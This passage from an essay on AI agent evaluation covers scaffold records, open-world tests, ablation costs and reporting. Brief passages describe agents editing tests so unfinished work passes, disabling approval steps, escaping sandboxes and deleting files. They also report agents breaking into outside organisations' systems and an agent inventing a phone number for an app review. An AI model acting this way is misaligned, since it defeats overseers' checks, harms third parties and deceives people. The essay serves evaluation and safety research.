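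Outside evaluators can also ask the developer whether it knows of ways to improve the model's performance. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR published a summary of this assurance and acknowledged that it had not verified the claim. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. Such an assurance is still useful, because a developer that knows of a much better scaffold would have to disclose it or make a false statement.

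### A portable record of the scaffold

Readers can't interpret a scaffold comparison if they don't know what the scaffolds contained. Gertler and colleagues cite a coding test in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in OpenCode and 12% in Cursor. In October 2026, they proposed a standard record that would accompany such scores. It identifies the model and the scaffold's version, and describes eight functions:

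- planning and the order of actions
- context and memory
- tools
- standing instructions
- the sandbox
- permissions
- checks and logs
- retries, timeouts and other runtime rules

For Cybench's pseudoterminal, the memory entry would include the opening prompt and the last three responses and observations, and the runtime entry the 15-turn limit. If the tool entry also explained that a command runs only after a newline, a reader would know roughly what to look for in GPT-4o's failed runs.

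Gertler and colleagues keep some functions separate, instead of combining them into a single "security" entry, because they can fail separately. An agent might delete important files inside an intact sandbox because nobody required it to ask first. Another might escape the sandbox, after which permission rules no longer constrain it.

The record must also cover changes to the scaffold during a run. An agent might edit a test so that incomplete work passes, give a new tool permission to write files, and then turn off the approval step for that tool. Each change could look minor, and none would appear in a description of the starting scaffold. In an ablation, the log should show whether the agent rebuilt the component the tester removed.

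Scaffolds also affect whether a model does harm. OpenAI found this after its agents broke into other organisations' systems in July 2026. In preliminary tests, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with a production scaffold and system prompt instead of the research set-up. Gertler and colleagues caution that this figure applies only to OpenAI's test.

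The proposal rests mostly on evidence from coding agents, so the eight functions may not fit other work as well. Gertler and colleagues suggest a small required core with additions for each field. A standard record would let a second team rebuild the comparison and try to improve on its results, though it wouldn't make a weak scaffold stronger.

### Testing on real tasks

Standard benchmarks leave out obstacles and opportunities that a real attacker would meet. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a few long, realistic tasks. These evaluations usually use live services, let people help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and have evaluators read the logs closely instead of relying on an average score.

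In their first experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it through Apple's review. It needed one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where some credentials were stored. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on tokens for development and the rest on repeatedly checking the review's status. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for the review. A pass/fail score would have left out the intervention, the spending and the invented phone number.

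Such a test can show that a model can do something its benchmark score didn't suggest. Human help is reasonable for this purpose, because attackers can also solve a CAPTCHA or restart a crashed server. But one or two runs are a poor way to compare scaffolds. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the variation between runs can exceed the difference between agents. A team could use an ordinary benchmark to choose two or three strong scaffolds, then try them on a realistic attack.

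Dangerous tests also can't be fully open. An agent should attack only an isolated copy of a network, or a system whose owner has agreed, while someone watches in real time. Kapoor and colleagues recommend real-time monitoring for open-world evaluations in general. They also recommend doing dry runs, stating clearly what the test measures, recording human help, publishing logs and reporting costs.

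### Cost, secrecy and time

Full factorial designs quickly become expensive because each added component doubles the number of runs. Five components make 32 combinations. With 180 tasks and five attempts per task, that is 28,800 runs, or $288,000 at $10 per run.

A team can spend less by first testing only the bare scaffold, the full scaffold, each component added alone and each component removed alone. For five components, this takes 12 versions and costs $108,000. If a component lowers performance when added alone but raises it in the full scaffold, the team has a reason to test more combinations. This design can miss some interactions, but it lets the team spend its money on the ones most likely to matter. Running fewer attempts in this first stage would lower the cost further.

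Publishing a strong attack scaffold could help attackers. The EU's Code deals with a similar problem by giving the AI Office the full report, apart from redactions that national security law requires, and the public a summary without sensitive material. Evaluators could publish the scaffold's general structure, budgets, scores and negative results, but give the exact prompts and stored attack methods only to regulators and vetted researchers. Withholding these details makes public replication harder, so at least one independent team should have access to the complete version.

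Outside evaluators may have only a week with a new model. They can write the plan, divide the tasks and build the scaffolds beforehand, using an older model to find faults. Once they have access, I would first run a working scaffold with a large token budget, then a second scaffold with different weaknesses. Ablations should come after that unless they are needed to diagnose a fault, because a precise comparison of two weak scaffolds does little to improve the estimate of what the model can do. Fine-tuning should also come before most ablations if it is relevant to the threat and the evaluators have access to it.

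### Wording for a negative result

A safety report should give the size of the drop, its uncertainty and the limits of the test in the same place. The following invented example assumes that adding search gained eight tasks and lost 16:

> Adding web search did not measurably improve the model's score. The model solved 38 of 180 held-out hacking tasks without search (21%, 95% interval 16% to 28%) and 30 with it (17%), a difference of −4.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.7 to +0.9). Both versions had three attempts per task and 10 million tokens per attempt, and the evaluators tuned both on tasks outside the test set. This result does not show that the model is less dangerous with web search or that search would not help an attacker. The risk assessment uses the higher score and does not treat it as an upper limit. The evaluators did not test fine-tuning or larger token budgets.
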